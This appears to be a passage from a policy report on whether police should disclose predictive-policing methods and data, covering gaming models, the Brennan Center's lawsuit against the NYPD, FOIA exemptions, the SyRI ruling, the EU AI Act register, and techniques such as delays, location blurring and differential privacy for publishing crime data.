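*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that publishing part of a rule can be better than publishing all of it. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people with 1.9 or more are qualified. For everyone, passing is worth the effort of raising their score by up to one point. If the decision-maker publishes the best cutoff, which is 2, everyone who starts at 1 or above has reason to reach it, and only 55% of the decisions are right.

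Now suppose the decision-maker uses a cutoff of 2 but says only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and people believe there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Going from 1.8 to 2 takes 0.2 units of effort but adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of passing. Unqualified people therefore stop short of 2 and fail, while those who start at 1.9 or above find it worthwhile to reach 2. Every decision is right, but only as long as people believe the cutoff is probably 1.8, which the decision-maker never uses.

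Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, also found that the best policy is generally between full disclosure and full secrecy. They assumed that people are very cautious and make an effort only if they are sure to pass under every rule the decision-maker might use. A smuggler who accepts some risk would not behave this way.

Partial secrecy may not last if people share what they learn. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated this with credit-card fraud data. At first, a hidden fixed rule did at least as well as a public system that chose randomly between two rules for each case. Once people had pooled about 100 decisions, the hidden rule did worse. The random system remained effective even though everyone knew both rules, because nobody knew which would apply to them. Randomising helped only when gaming the system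 was neither very easy nor very hard.

A smuggling organisation could pool its drivers' experience in the same way. It would probably need many more than 100 trips, because most people in the simulation reported a clear and correct decision, while a driver who gets through without being stopped learns very little about the Border Patrol's rule.

### When should police announce where they will be?

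A rule that makes fewer mistakes does not necessarily prevent more crime. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares students preparing for an exam to speeding drivers. In both cases, the choice is whether to spread a weak incentive widely or concentrate it where people know it applies.

Suppose drivers gain $10 from speeding on each mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine is $150. Police have ten cars, and each can watch one mile. If the police keep the locations secret, the expected fine is $15 per mile, so nobody speeds. With only five cars, the expected fine falls to $7.50 and everyone speeds. The police would then do better to announce which five miles they are watching, because drivers would slow down there. Lazear similarly recommends telling students who find learning difficult exactly what an exam requires.

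A burglar who avoids a published box can burgle a different street, whereas speeding on one mile does not replace speeding on another. The reason for publicity in the speeding case may therefore not apply to burglary, even in a city with few patrols. If most burglars moved to other streets, publishing the boxes would achieve little.

### Can secret data weaken deterrence?

Ichihashi (2023), in *Privacy, Transparency, and Policing*, built a model in which police who can gather information covertly deter no crime. People in the model differ in how much they gain from crime, and police can search only a limited share of them. The police want both to reduce crime and to catch criminals. If the risk of a search deterred someone, police who secretly knew this would rather search a person who was going to offend. The deterred person would anticipate that and offend too. As a result, everyone either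 faces a search risk too small to deter them or gains enough from crime to accept the risk.

If people can see what the police learn about them, the police do better by limiting what they learn. The best plan groups the people with the most to gain from crime with others who have less to gain. The police can't tell them apart, so they keep searching both, and the searches deter those with less to gain.

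Suppose the gains from crime are spread evenly between 0 and 1, police can search 10% of people, and getting caught costs 2.5. The model then gives these crime rates:

| What the police can learn | Share of people who commit a crime |
|---|---|
| Anything, covertly | 100% |
| Nothing, so they search at random | 75% |
| Limited information, openly | 50% |

The model assumes that information is free and that people correctly work out how the police will behave. It can also describe places instead of people, but then each person has only one place to commit a crime, so crime cannot move elsewhere. Its prediction of no deterrence is too extreme for real policing. In Jabri's study, sending PredPol boxes to officers reduced crime even though offenders did not have the list of boxes. The model is more useful as a warning that police who value arrests may use secret data to catch offenders, even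 if this deters fewer people.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) gives a formal argument for secrecy. In its model, an enforcement agency gets new data only by monitoring people. People know that the agency wants more data, so they offend less. If they can see the same detection records as the agency, they can work out what it believes at every moment, and the extra deterrence disappears.

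The two models lead to opposite conclusions partly because they are about different information. Ichihashi's result supports openness about what the police collect and what they learn from it about each person, while the other model supports secrecy about detections. A police department could act on some of both by publishing its data sources and withholding records of its latest stops and arrests, but neither model gives a reason to publish tonight's boxes.

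### Which police secrets are like a key?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, a piece of information that users can easily change if it leaks, should have to stay secret. Computer-security engineers call this principle open design. If security instead depends on hiding the design, users need a new system when the design leaks.

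Some police secrets are much easier to replace than others:

| Secret | Can the police replace it after a leak? |
|---|---|
| Tonight's random draw of patrols | Yes, by drawing again |
| Tonight's ranked list of boxes | Only partly, because most of the boxes return the next day |
| Formula and parameters | Yes, but a good new formula would pick many of the same places |
| Rule for flagging drivers | Yes, but the new rule may catch fewer smugglers |
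| A person's risk score | Hardly, because it depends on the person's age and record |

The random draw in a patrol plan is the only part of a prediction system that closely resembles an encryption key. Users can pick a key at random because it does not have to describe anything. A crime forecast has to follow crime, so the police cannot replace it with a completely different one and still send officers to the right places. Police therefore have a reason to add chance to patrol plans where practical and to keep the draw secret. Some other information should also stay secret, because a leaked risk score, for example, can put a person in danger, and the leak is worse when nobody can change the score.

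Hiding the method may still slow offenders down. Geary and Gouk's results support this for a fixed rule that few people have tested. But police who rely on a hidden method need a plan for when it leaks, as PredPol's forecasts did.

### What secrecy can hide

Cofone and Strandburg note that loose proxies are both easier to game and more likely to produce wrong decisions. An agency with a poor system may therefore have a real reason to fear gaming, and that fear also gives it an excuse to hide the system's flaws. If police say that offenders could defeat a system just by learning what it measures, a court or city council has good reason to ask how well it works.

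Outsiders can find design flaws that the police and the vendor have missed or ignored. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* could analyse PredPol's method because PredPol had published it. The paper's simplest model has one officer and two areas, and each area should get a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. The model generously assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in whichever area they patrol. Even so, if the system learns only from crimes the officer discovers, it sends the officer more and more often to the area with the higher crime rate. An area with 55% of the crime can end up with nearly all of the patrols.

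Other errors show up only when forecasts are compared with what happened. The Markup could measure the accuracy of Plainfield's forecasts only because it had both the forecasts and the crime reports. Old forecasts are therefore especially valuable for accountability, and they are much less useful to a burglar than tonight's forecasts.

Courts do not reliably oversee police systems that the public cannot see. In *Visible Policing*, Bloch-Wehba argues that new surveillance technology tends to operate without meaningful oversight. Changes in how courts interpret the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches, have also let police use more of this technology with little scrutiny from judges.

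Inspectors can also find errors by reviewing internal records that stay unpublished. The inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago found serious problems this way, without giving offenders a list of patrols. But such reviews can come too late for the people a system has scored. Chicago's appeared two months after the police stopped using their list of scored people.

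## What have courts and lawmakers required police to disclose?

The leading cases do not settle whether a police department must publish its forecasting formula. Judges have mostly asked governments to explain exactly how a disclosure would cause harm, and governments have lost when they could not. In New York, a judge ordered the police to release old forecasts, but the police said their software had not stored most of them. European Union lawmakers chose to have police systems listed in a register that only officials can read.

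### The claim that a programmer could copy New York's forecasts

In June 2016 the Brennan Center asked New York's police for nine kinds of records about forecasting software, including the input data, the weight given to each variable, the algorithms, past forecasts and any audits. The police refused the whole request two weeks later, saying the records would reveal "non-routine techniques and procedures". They rejected an appeal in August, and the Brennan Center sued in December.

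The city's lawyers argued for secrecy in April 2017 in *Respondents' Memorandum of Law in Support of the Verified Answer* (Carter and Mbaye, 2017). They relied on a sworn statement by Evan Levine, the assistant commissioner who had written the software with colleagues. Levine said that a programmer with the weights or the code could run them on public crime databases and "make the same predictions" as the police. The lawyers added that people could then predict where officers would be, which would put the officers at risk.

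Levine was probably right about lasting hot spots. But the lawyers also wrote that the algorithms depended on data in the police's own databases and were "constantly learning and evolving". If so, a copy that used public data and last year's weights would match the original less and less over time. The claim about officers' locations is weaker, because the lawyers gave no figures for how often officers went to the predicted locations.

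New York's Freedom of Information Law lets police withhold non-routine investigative techniques. The main precedent is *Fink v. Lefkowitz*, a 1979 case about a manual for investigating nursing homes. The state's highest court wrote that the law was not meant "to furnish the safecracker with the combination to the safe". It held that a technique is probably not routine if disclosing it would create a substantial likelihood that offenders could evade detection by changing their behaviour.

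Carter and Mbaye also cited a 2016 decision that let the police withhold details of vans that X-ray vehicles and buildings. Records of where the vans had been would have let a terrorist work out where they were not. But that case was about police deployment, which forecasting code does not reveal.

### Why the Brennan Center gave up the code

In May 2017 the Brennan Center withdrew its request for the algorithm and code. It asked instead for the model's input crime data and its forecasts, both only up to six months before the judge's decision. Levinson-Waldman testified to the city council that October that this was a show of good faith to speed up the release of other records, and that the Brennan Center had not conceded that the police could lawfully withhold the code.

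The two sides argued the point that August, according to a transcript from the New York Supreme Court (2017), which is a trial court despite its name. Ellison Merkel, for the Brennan Center, said the six-month gap would stop anyone from using the data to predict where officers "might be today or tomorrow or next week". Judge Barbara Jaffe asked whether people had become much more sophisticated about this kind of thing. Merkel agreed but said nobody could simply deduce a forecast, because the algorithm had many steps and kept changing as it learned.

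Lesley Berson Mbaye, for the city, replied that one of the algorithms was already public. Levine had described it in a journal article, which the Brennan Center had then filed with the court. Mbaye called the article "a starting point" that would become dangerous if the input data were public too.

This reply helps the city's argument because releasing the data would have removed an obstacle to copying the forecasts. But it also weakens the argument, because the police had let a senior official publish an algorithm that they now described as a danger to officers. Mbaye did not mention anyone who had misused the article, though it had been out for only about seven months.

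### What the judge decided, and what she left open

In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), decided on 22 December, Jaffe started from the rule that government records are public unless the agency gives a "particularized and specific justification" for withholding them. The table shows the outcome for each kind of record.

| Records | December 2017 decision | What happened next |
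|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | No ruling, because the Brennan Center had withdrawn the request | The police kept them secret |
| Input data | Refused, because it needed a new request | The police refused the new request in July 2018 |
| Past forecasts | Release everything up to June 2017 | The police released some, and said the software had not stored most of them |
| Levine's notes on the software | Release | The police released them with the formulas blacked out |
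| Emails with software companies | Release, removing only phone and social security numbers | The police released emails |
| Results of the companies' trial | The judge would inspect them privately first | The police released presentations about the trial |

The police argued that releasing the forecasts and Levine's notes would endanger the security of their computers. Jaffe rejected this because the police offered no expert evidence of how it would happen. The exemption they cited is meant to prevent attacks on computer systems, and a list of old forecast boxes would not obviously help someone attack one.

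Jaffe refused to order the release of the input data on procedural grounds, without finding that the data were dangerous. The Brennan Center had not clearly asked for them until its reply, the last document it filed before the hearing, so the police had not had a fair chance to say which exemptions applied.

She also refused to consider the argument about officers' safety, because the police had not raised that exemption in their letters to the Brennan Center before the lawsuit. She quoted the exemption for investigative techniques, but her reasons for releasing the forecasts and notes dealt only with computer security. She therefore did not rule on whether crime forecasting is a routine technique, or whether a programmer could reproduce the forecasts. A police department in another case could still make both arguments.

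In *Affidavit in Support of Motion for Leave to Reargue*, Mbaye (2018) complained on the city's behalf that the court had "overlooked" the argument about investigative techniques and had ruled only on the one about computers. Mbaye wanted Levine's notes kept secret because they recorded how the algorithms had developed. She also objected that the judge had chosen the period for the forecasts herself, without hearing how much work producing them would take.

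The Brennan Center also asked the court to reconsider. Kirpalani, Merkel and Lee (2018), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Limited Reargument*, pointed out that the police had never searched for records of how they used the software, such as how often it led to a prosecution. Jaffe denied both motions on 5 July 2018. According to the Brennan Center, she also issued an order that month rejecting exemptions the police had claimed for certain other documents.

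### The second request for input data

On the day Jaffe denied the motions, the Brennan Center sent the new request she had said it needed. Its *Freedom of Information Law Request* (2018) asked for all records used to train or run the police's six algorithms between 2013 and 2017. The police had one algorithm each for shootings, burglaries, robberies, felony assaults, grand larcenies and vehicle thefts.

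The police refused four days later. In *Request FOIL-2018-056-04000 Closed* (2018), they wrote that the law did not require them to create a document and that the request did not describe a record well enough to search for. They did not mention crime or safety. Levinson-Waldman forwarded the refusal to a colleague and wondered how asking for existing records could require creating new ones. As of April 2020, the police had still not released the data.

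The Intercept (2018) reported that researchers elsewhere had used such data to re-engineer forecasting programs, as Lum and Isaac did with Oakland's records. A burglar could try the same, but the request only covered records through the end of 2017, so the newest would have been six months old even if police had released them immediately.

### What the released records showed

The police began releasing records in November 2018 and finished in April 2019, almost three years after the first request. The Brennan Center received about 2,600 pages, including maps of some forecasts.

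Most of the forecasts were missing. In April 2019 a police official swore that the software did not "store, maintain, or recreate past output predictions". This made the city's objection that producing years of forecasts would be burdensome irrelevant, and the six-month delay that both sides had argued over made little practical difference. The Brennan Center explained in 2020 that the police also kept no log of who created or looked at a forecast, so an auditor could not check whether officers had followed one.

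Levine's notes were more informative. The software divided the city into 500-by-500-foot boxes and gave each one a score:

score of a box = the sum of the weights of the past crimes recorded in it

Each weight depended on how many days ago the crime had happened. The police blacked out all three weighting formulas: one for robbery and grand larceny; one for burglary, shootings, murder and rape; and one for felony assault and vehicle theft.

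Someone who has the notes but not the formula may not be able to tell which of two boxes the police would rank first. In a hypothetical example, Box A had two burglaries ten days ago and Box B had three 60 days ago. If a crime's weight halves every 30 days, A scores 1.59 and B scores 0.75, so A ranks first. If it halves once a year, A scores 1.96 and B scores 2.68, so B ranks first.

But the notes also explain that the police chose the formulas by trying several on 18 months of crime reports and picking those that predicted crime best. An outsider could do the same with public reports and might end up with similar weights. Blacking out the formulas would probably have slowed a competent programmer only a little.

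Levine compared three ways of choosing ten boxes a week in each precinct, using shootings from April 2014 to March 2015:

| Method | Share of shootings in the chosen boxes |
|---|---|
| Count the shootings of the past 28 days | 3.5% |
| Version 1, weighted by date | 14.7% |
| Version 2, a test version | 20.0% |

Version 2 also used the season, 911 calls about gunfire, and details of each shooting, such as whether it involved a gang. Ten boxes in each of the 77 precincts cover only about 2% of the city, so predicting the locations of 20% of the shootings is a good result. The comparison with the simple count is less impressive, because that count covered only the past 28 days. A precinct with two shootings in that time has at most two boxes with any shootings, so the other eight are chosen almost arbitrarily. A count over a full year would have been a fairer test.

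A July 2015 presentation in Levine's notes describes the police department's own algorithm and its results. This contradicts the Brennan Center's overview of the documents, which says that the police decided to develop their own algorithm after testing three companies' products in 2016.

The records did not answer the questions behind the lawsuit. Researchers could not measure whether the forecasts concentrated on Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods, because they lacked the input data and a long run of forecasts. The Brennan Center (2021) wrote that the department's "opacity" prevented a definitive analysis of its algorithm. The Center learned far more about the methods of the three companies whose software the police had tested.

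### The federal test: a risk of "circumvention of the law"

The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies such as the FBI and CBP, but not to city police. Exemption 7(E) lets agencies withhold records that would reveal techniques and procedures for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions. They can also withhold guidelines for those investigations or prosecutions if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law" (quoted in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(E)*).

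Courts disagree about whether the phrase about risk applies to techniques as well as guidelines. Some apply it only to guidelines, so an agency can withhold a technique without showing that anyone could exploit it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many of these cases, requires a risk for both, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 7(E)*. This difference can decide a case about a forecasting algorithm, which could count as a technique. A requester in Washington can argue that knowing the algorithm would not help an offender, but a judge elsewhere may consider that argument irrelevant.

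Even in Washington, the test is easy to meet. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS*, a 2009 case about tax settlement guidelines, the appeals court explained that an agency needs to show only a chance of a reasonably expected risk, not that the risk is certain or that people will break the law. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7*, agencies must also consider whether they can reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

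The federal case closest to a dispute over police prediction concerns CBP's Analytical Framework for Intelligence, which combines government databases with files from commercial data brokers and information from the internet. EPIC, a privacy group that sued for records about the system, says secret tools then assign "risk assessments" to travellers, including US citizens on domestic trips.

Judge Reggie Walton first ruled against CBP because it had described the withheld material only by category, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Elec. Privacy and Info. Ctr. v. CBP* (2016). CBP tried again, and in March 2017 Walton accepted that disclosure would risk circumvention of the law, according to the department's summary of the second ruling (2017). The appeals court upheld that ruling in August and added that the exemption is not limited to criminal investigations, as a Department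 of Justice summary reports.

Walton considered the same system both times, and the agency won after it properly justified its secrecy. New York's police might also have done better if an expert had supported their claim about computer security. An agency that must give reasons has to consider each record, but the public will not necessarily see more.

Agencies have also cited the risk of hacking to withhold records under 7(E). In *Long v. ICE*, researchers asked for the structure of immigration enforcement databases, and the government argued that releasing it could help someone attack the databases. The researchers replied that a cyber-attack is not a "circumvention of the law" under the exemption, and that an attack was unlikely anyway. According to Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, the district court still held that the exemption could apply to database structures.

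The federal test would probably protect the Border Patrol's rule for flagging drivers, because a smuggler who knew the rule could take another route. It would give much less protection to a formula like PredPol's, since courts generally do not let agencies withhold techniques the public already knows well. Years-old forecasts should be the hardest to withhold in a court that requires agencies to show a risk from disclosure, because an agency would have to explain how the forecasts could help anyone avoid the police now.

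### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was Dutch government software for finding possible benefit and tax fraud. It linked records from different agencies, compared them with a risk model, and reported people who seemed worth investigating. The authorities used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. Civil-rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

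The Dutch state had refused to publish SyRI's risk model or the indicators in it. It argued, as police do, that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew what the system looked for. It told the court that SyRI made only simple comparisons and did not use self-learning methods to build profiles.

The court answered that it could not verify the state's description of the system because the state had not given it enough information. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had reported them, and those people could not see how the software had reached its result. No one could rule out that the system was treating people differently because they were poor or came from immigrant families.

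The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, and they did not say that a government must always publish its risk model. They objected to a law that allowed secrecy without enough safeguards to make up for it. An independent body that could examine the model in private might have been one such safeguard. The government did not appeal.

In the New York case, Jaffe had to decide whether particular documents fell under an exemption, so the police could have won by showing that disclosure was risky. In The Hague, even a real risk of gaming would not have been enough, because the state also had to show that someone could check whether the system was fair. A police force that keeps its method secret and does not store its forecasts would find that hard to show. However, the Hague ruling applies most directly to person-based scores. A list of map squares does not use personal data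 in the same way, so someone living in a forecast square would find it harder to bring a similar case.

### A register that the public cannot read

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some predictions of crime and regulates others. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has forbidden using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover software that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime based on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime.

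A score like Chicago's looks like profiling, but a force could argue that it does not rely "solely" on profiling because its officers also consider other evidence before they act. The ban is also limited to the risk of committing a crime, whereas Chicago's score included the risk of being shot.

Police systems that assess the risk of offending, and that the Act doesn't ban, generally count as "high-risk", as do systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim. The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems. Most of it will be public, but police, migration and border systems go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open.

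Article 49 also requires less detail in the entries for police systems. Other providers have to describe briefly what data their system uses and how it works, but law enforcement entries leave this out. The officials who can read the secure section will therefore learn that a system exists, who supplies it and what it is for. They will have to use their other powers to inspect the system to find out how it reaches its results.

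This is a compromise between secrecy and oversight, but it hides general descriptions that many vendors already advertise. Keeping the entries secret mainly makes it harder for journalists and residents to know which system to ask about.

Place-based forecasts mostly fall outside these rules. They do not assess individuals, so the ban does not normally apply, and the Act does not list them among high-risk police uses. A European police force could therefore use a system like PredPol without registering it, even in the secure section of the EU database.

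The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including the police uses, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

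### Describing the tools: New York's POST Act and Britain's register

New York's source-code bill, which Levinson-Waldman supported, would originally have gone much further than the EU. Before passing it in December 2017, the city council replaced the requirement to publish code with a task force to study automated decisions.

The council's next attempt was the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which *Written Testimony of Angel Diaz* (Diaz, 2019) explained while it was still a bill. The bill would require the police to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance tool, covering what the tool can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data, and any internal audits. Diaz, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, argued that these policies would not reveal operational details that could compromise investigations.

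The council passed the act in June 2020, and the police published their first policies the following year. The city's inspector general for the police later criticised these policies for using general language and covering several technologies in one document. In 2025 the council passed amendments that require more detailed disclosure.

The act may not cover crime forecasts. It defines surveillance technology mainly as tools that collect or process information such as video, location or biometric data, but police can make a forecast from crime reports alone. However, New York's forecasts run inside the Domain Awareness System, the police's network of cameras, sensors and databases, which the act covers. A policy that properly addressed the forecasts would have had to describe any audits of them, so residents could have learned without a lawsuit that nobody was keeping a log.

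Britain has a public register of algorithms used by government. Public bodies use a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people use its results. They can leave out details that they could withhold from a freedom of information request. The government first published the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024.

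Local police forces were exempt from the compulsory scheme but could join voluntarily. Hampshire and Thames Valley police joined early and registered a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse. Few other forces followed, so the register left out most of the forces that Amnesty International counted.

The template would suit place-based forecasts well. It requires a general description of the method and data but no output, so a police force could complete it without revealing any predicted locations. The POST Act likewise requires police to disclose rules and capabilities, not where officers will be. But neither the act nor the template requires police to save old forecasts, so outsiders still could not test them.

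## How can police data be published with less risk?

To check a system's forecasts, outsiders need old forecasts, crime reports and some record of where officers went, because a description of the software is not enough. Police can publish all three kinds of records in forms that are of little use to offenders. A delay of a few weeks hides most of the recent crimes that would help someone reconstruct tonight's forecast. Approximate locations make victims harder to identify, though neither measure hides the places where crime has been high for years.

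### What each kind of record reveals

| Release | What an offender gains | What an auditor can check | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime reports | Lasting hot spots and, if the reports are fresh, a rough copy of tonight's list | Whether crimes happened where the software forecast them | Block-level locations after a delay |
| Past forecasts | The grid, the boxes that keep coming back, and examples for tuning a copy | Accuracy, and which neighbourhoods the software targeted | Complete lists after about a month |
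| Patrol records | Routines and gaps or, if the records are live, the position of each car | Whether officers followed the forecast, and which areas got the most patrols | Monthly totals by neighbourhood, with full logs for auditors |
| Model description | The general idea, which many offenders could guess | Whether the inputs make sense | Full publication |
| Weights | Little for a place-based forecast without fresh reports; for a rule that flags drivers, which habits to change | How much each input counts | Publication, unless people can easily change what the model measures |
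| Code | Exact settings, but no forecast without the data | Programming errors, and whether the description is accurate | Publication without passwords or personal data, or a private review |

These are rough judgements, and some releases are riskier together. Someone with old forecasts and crime reports for the same dates could use them to tune a copy of the prediction system. Delaying the crime reports limits the harm from the other releases too, because the copy would lack data on the latest crimes.

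Patrol records can stay useful to an offender for longer than forecasts do. If officers visit a certain box at nine every evening, a burglar may need only last year's log to work out that ten is a better time to come. If officers choose the time at random, the log shows only how often they visit. A force that patrols unpredictably can therefore publish more of its old records.

### How much a delay hides

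In the Los Angeles formula, the extra risk from a crime fades at a rate called ω. After d days, the share of that risk left is exp(−ω × d). The table shows this for a rate of 0.1 per day and for a much slower one.

| Days since the crime | Extra risk left if ω is 0.1 | Extra risk left if ω is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 7 | 50% | 87% |
| 30 | 5% | 55% |
| 180 | 0.0000015% | 3% |

The same percentages show how useful a delayed file is to an outsider. If crimes occur steadily and the short-term risk fades at the faster rate, a file that ends seven days ago still accounts for half of that risk in tonight's forecast, and one that ends 30 days ago accounts for 5%. Extending the delay from 30 days to the six months ordered in New York would then hide only that last 5%. At the slower rate, a force would need a delay of 150 days to hide as much as 30 days would at the faster one. A force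 should therefore calculate the delay from its own model.

Delaying publication by any reasonable period will not hide a lasting hot spot. Suppose a box has about 18 burglaries a year, or 0.05 a day. A 12-month file that ended six months ago will also show about 18 if conditions there have not changed.

Publication delays already vary widely. Chicago updates its public file daily but leaves out the most recent week, according to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*. At the faster rate, that hides half of the short-term risk. In February 2018 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department replaced its daily feed with a monthly one, saying this would be more accurate. *LAPD's Open Crime Data Crisis* (2025), by SpotCrime, a company that turns public crime data into maps and alerts, put the average delay at 45 days, which would hide about 99% of the short-term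 risk. SpotCrime complained about the change, and the daily feed was back by late April 2018.

Delaying publication withholds the recent reports that residents most want. Someone deciding whether to fix a side gate needs to know about last week's burglaries. A force could instead publish counts for each neighbourhood within a day or two and add the block-level records a month later.

### Moving each crime to a map point

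For crimes in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, data.police.uk publishes the month but not the day or hour. The site also replaces each crime's true location with the nearest point on a fixed list. The list has more than 750,000 points, according to *An exploration of the progress of open crime data* (Quinn, Cooke and Monaghan, 2019).

*Modeling Spatially Obfuscated Street-Crime Data using Log-Gaussian Cox Processes on Metric Graphs* (Jiang and Bolin, 2026) explains how the site's operators made the list. They began with the centre of every road in England and Wales and added places such as parks, airports and shopping centres. They then counted the postal addresses closest to each point and deleted any point that had between one and seven, so every remaining point stands for at least eight addresses or for none. American cities use simpler methods. Chicago and Los Angeles give the block,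 and San Francisco gives a nearby intersection.

Leaving out the day of each crime probably does more to stop someone rebuilding a short-term forecast than moving the location does. With ω at 0.1, a burglary from 30 June still has 90% of its extra risk on 1 July and one from 1 June has 5%, but the file dates both only as June.

But leaving out the day of each crime also prevents some audits. The Markup tested PredPol in Plainfield by checking whether crimes happened in or just outside the predicted boxes during the predicted shifts. Nobody could repeat that test with data.police.uk, even if a British force published all its old forecasts.

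### How far the blurring distorts analysis

*UK open source crime data* (Tompson, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) compared the public file with one large metropolitan force's own records for five types of crime at four geographic levels. Jiang and Bolin cite the study as evidence that the blurring can substantially reduce accuracy, especially in fine-scale analysis, and can distort results systematically. Comparing the data at several levels matters because a file can be good enough for comparing districts but still misleading about streets.

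One example of the distortion, from a guest post published by the Oxford Internet Institute, is disorder at a pub that appears on the map outside someone's house, which might affect the house's price and insurance. Crimes on a bus or train can cause a similar problem. Quinn and colleagues found that the British Transport Police assign some of them to the end of the journey, so a busy station may look more dangerous than it is.

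Statisticians can allow for some of the location errors in published crime data. Tompson and colleagues developed a model to do this. Jiang and Bolin developed a model that treats each map point as standing for all the stretches of street closest to it. They applied their model to thefts from the person, robberies, drug offences and bicycle thefts in the City of London from 2023 to 2025, and it fitted all four better than a model that took the map points as exact. They did not have the true locations, so the better fit does not prove that their model found where the crimes happened.

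In Jiang and Bolin's simulations, crime depended strongly on the walking distance to the nearest bar. A model that allowed for the blurring but measured distance in a straight line found almost no effect from bars. The test favoured Jiang and Bolin's own model, because they had used the same kind of model to generate the crimes. Still, a researcher using public data could wrongly tell a city council that bars make no difference.

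Before publishing, a police force can compare the original data with the disguised version to measure how much the disguise has distorted it. *Privacy risk in GeoData* (2024), a survey of ways to disguise locations, lists suitable measures, such as how far the points have moved and whether the clusters are still there. If the force published the results, researchers would know which questions they could use the data to answer.

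### Identifying victims

Delaying the release of police data helps against burglars who would use it to avoid patrols. It does less to protect victims from strangers who want to find them, because an address can still identify a victim of sexual assault many years later.

Quinn and colleagues describe how someone could use exact coordinates to find an address, and then a name and telephone number. A company could use these details to sell alarms to people who have just been burgled. A house where a sexual offence took place could also acquire a lasting stigma. Quinn and colleagues give these examples as reasons for blurring locations, but don't present them as cases that have happened in Britain.

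With eight addresses at each map point, a stranger who sees one burglary there has a one in eight chance of guessing the right home. Extra details can undo this protection. If the record also said the victim was an 81-year-old woman, and only one lived at those addresses, a neighbour would know who she was. Crosstown's *Public access to Los Angeles crime data begins to go dark* (2024) noted that the old Los Angeles file gave the place, the time and information about the victim. The LAPD now also has a separate data set about victims, with demographic details for each incident. Keeping victim details separate from places and times helps only if outsiders cannot match the rows, for example by a shared case number.

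Reference numbers can also link a crime to named people in court papers. British police forces upload several of these numbers so that officials can match crimes to court results, but *About data.police.uk* says that the site does not publish them.

Blurring a location to the nearest block would not protect a victim from someone who already knows her address. A violent man who sees a record of an assault on his block yesterday could conclude that his partner has called the police. Leaving out the date or delaying the record might protect her. A police force therefore has a good reason to publish less detail about domestic violence than about car theft.

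### Larger areas and missing cases

A force can also publish counts for larger areas, such as square kilometres. Each would contain about 44 boxes of 150 by 150 metres, so an outsider would know only that a burglary happened in one of them. An auditor could still check whether the police targeted poor neighbourhoods, but could not tell whether the predictions for individual boxes were accurate.

Combining types of crime has a similar drawback. Data.police.uk puts violent and sexual offences in one category. Its vehicle crime figures include interfering with a vehicle, which carries a maximum of 12 weeks in prison, but Quinn and colleagues found that the figures left out aggravated vehicle taking, which can involve a death. They could find no clear reason for such broad categories, given that the site had already disguised the locations.

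Removing rare cases protects people whose records stand out. A force might hide any count below three, or withhold the location of every sexual offence. It also has to check that the totals don't reveal the hidden counts. If a district reports 12 burglaries and five of its six areas add up to 11, anyone can work out that the sixth area had one.

Auditors need to know what data is missing and why. The Chicago study dropped 85,695 records because of missing values. A blank location could mean the police withheld it or a clerk forgot to enter it. A force can make clear which by marking what it has withheld and publishing how many records are affected.

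### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about any one person. Under this limit, as *Differentially Private Spatial Decompositions* (2011) explains, what people can learn from the data does not differ much whether or not a given person's record is included. For every possible published result:

chance of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it

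The same limit must hold whether the record is added or removed. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5, neither change can make any result more than about 1.65 times as likely.

To meet this limit, a force can add a random number, positive or negative, to the count in each box before publishing it. With the usual method and an ε of 0.5, this noise changes the count by two crimes on average. Suppose one box had two burglaries this week and another had none. The empty box would have the higher published count about 28% of the time. If the boxes had 40 and 20 burglaries over a year, the noise would reverse their order about once in 7,000 times. Like a delay, the noise hides short-lived clusters and leaves lasting hot spots visible.

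Noise also creates false hot spots. In a city with 10,000 boxes that had no burglaries, about 34 would appear to have had more than ten. If an auditor added up 52 noisy weekly counts, the noise in the annual total would have a standard deviation of about 20, too much to reliably tell apart the boxes with 40 and 20 burglaries. The force should publish a separate annual count, though publishing a second count of the same crimes weakens the privacy guarantee.

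Repeat victims need more protection. To hide whether a household that reported three burglaries is in the data, the force would have to add three times as much noise as for one that reported a single burglary. *Differentially Private Spatial Decompositions* points out that dividing a map according to the true data can also leak information, even if every count is noisy. If a city used small squares only where crime was dense, the squares would show where the hot spots were.

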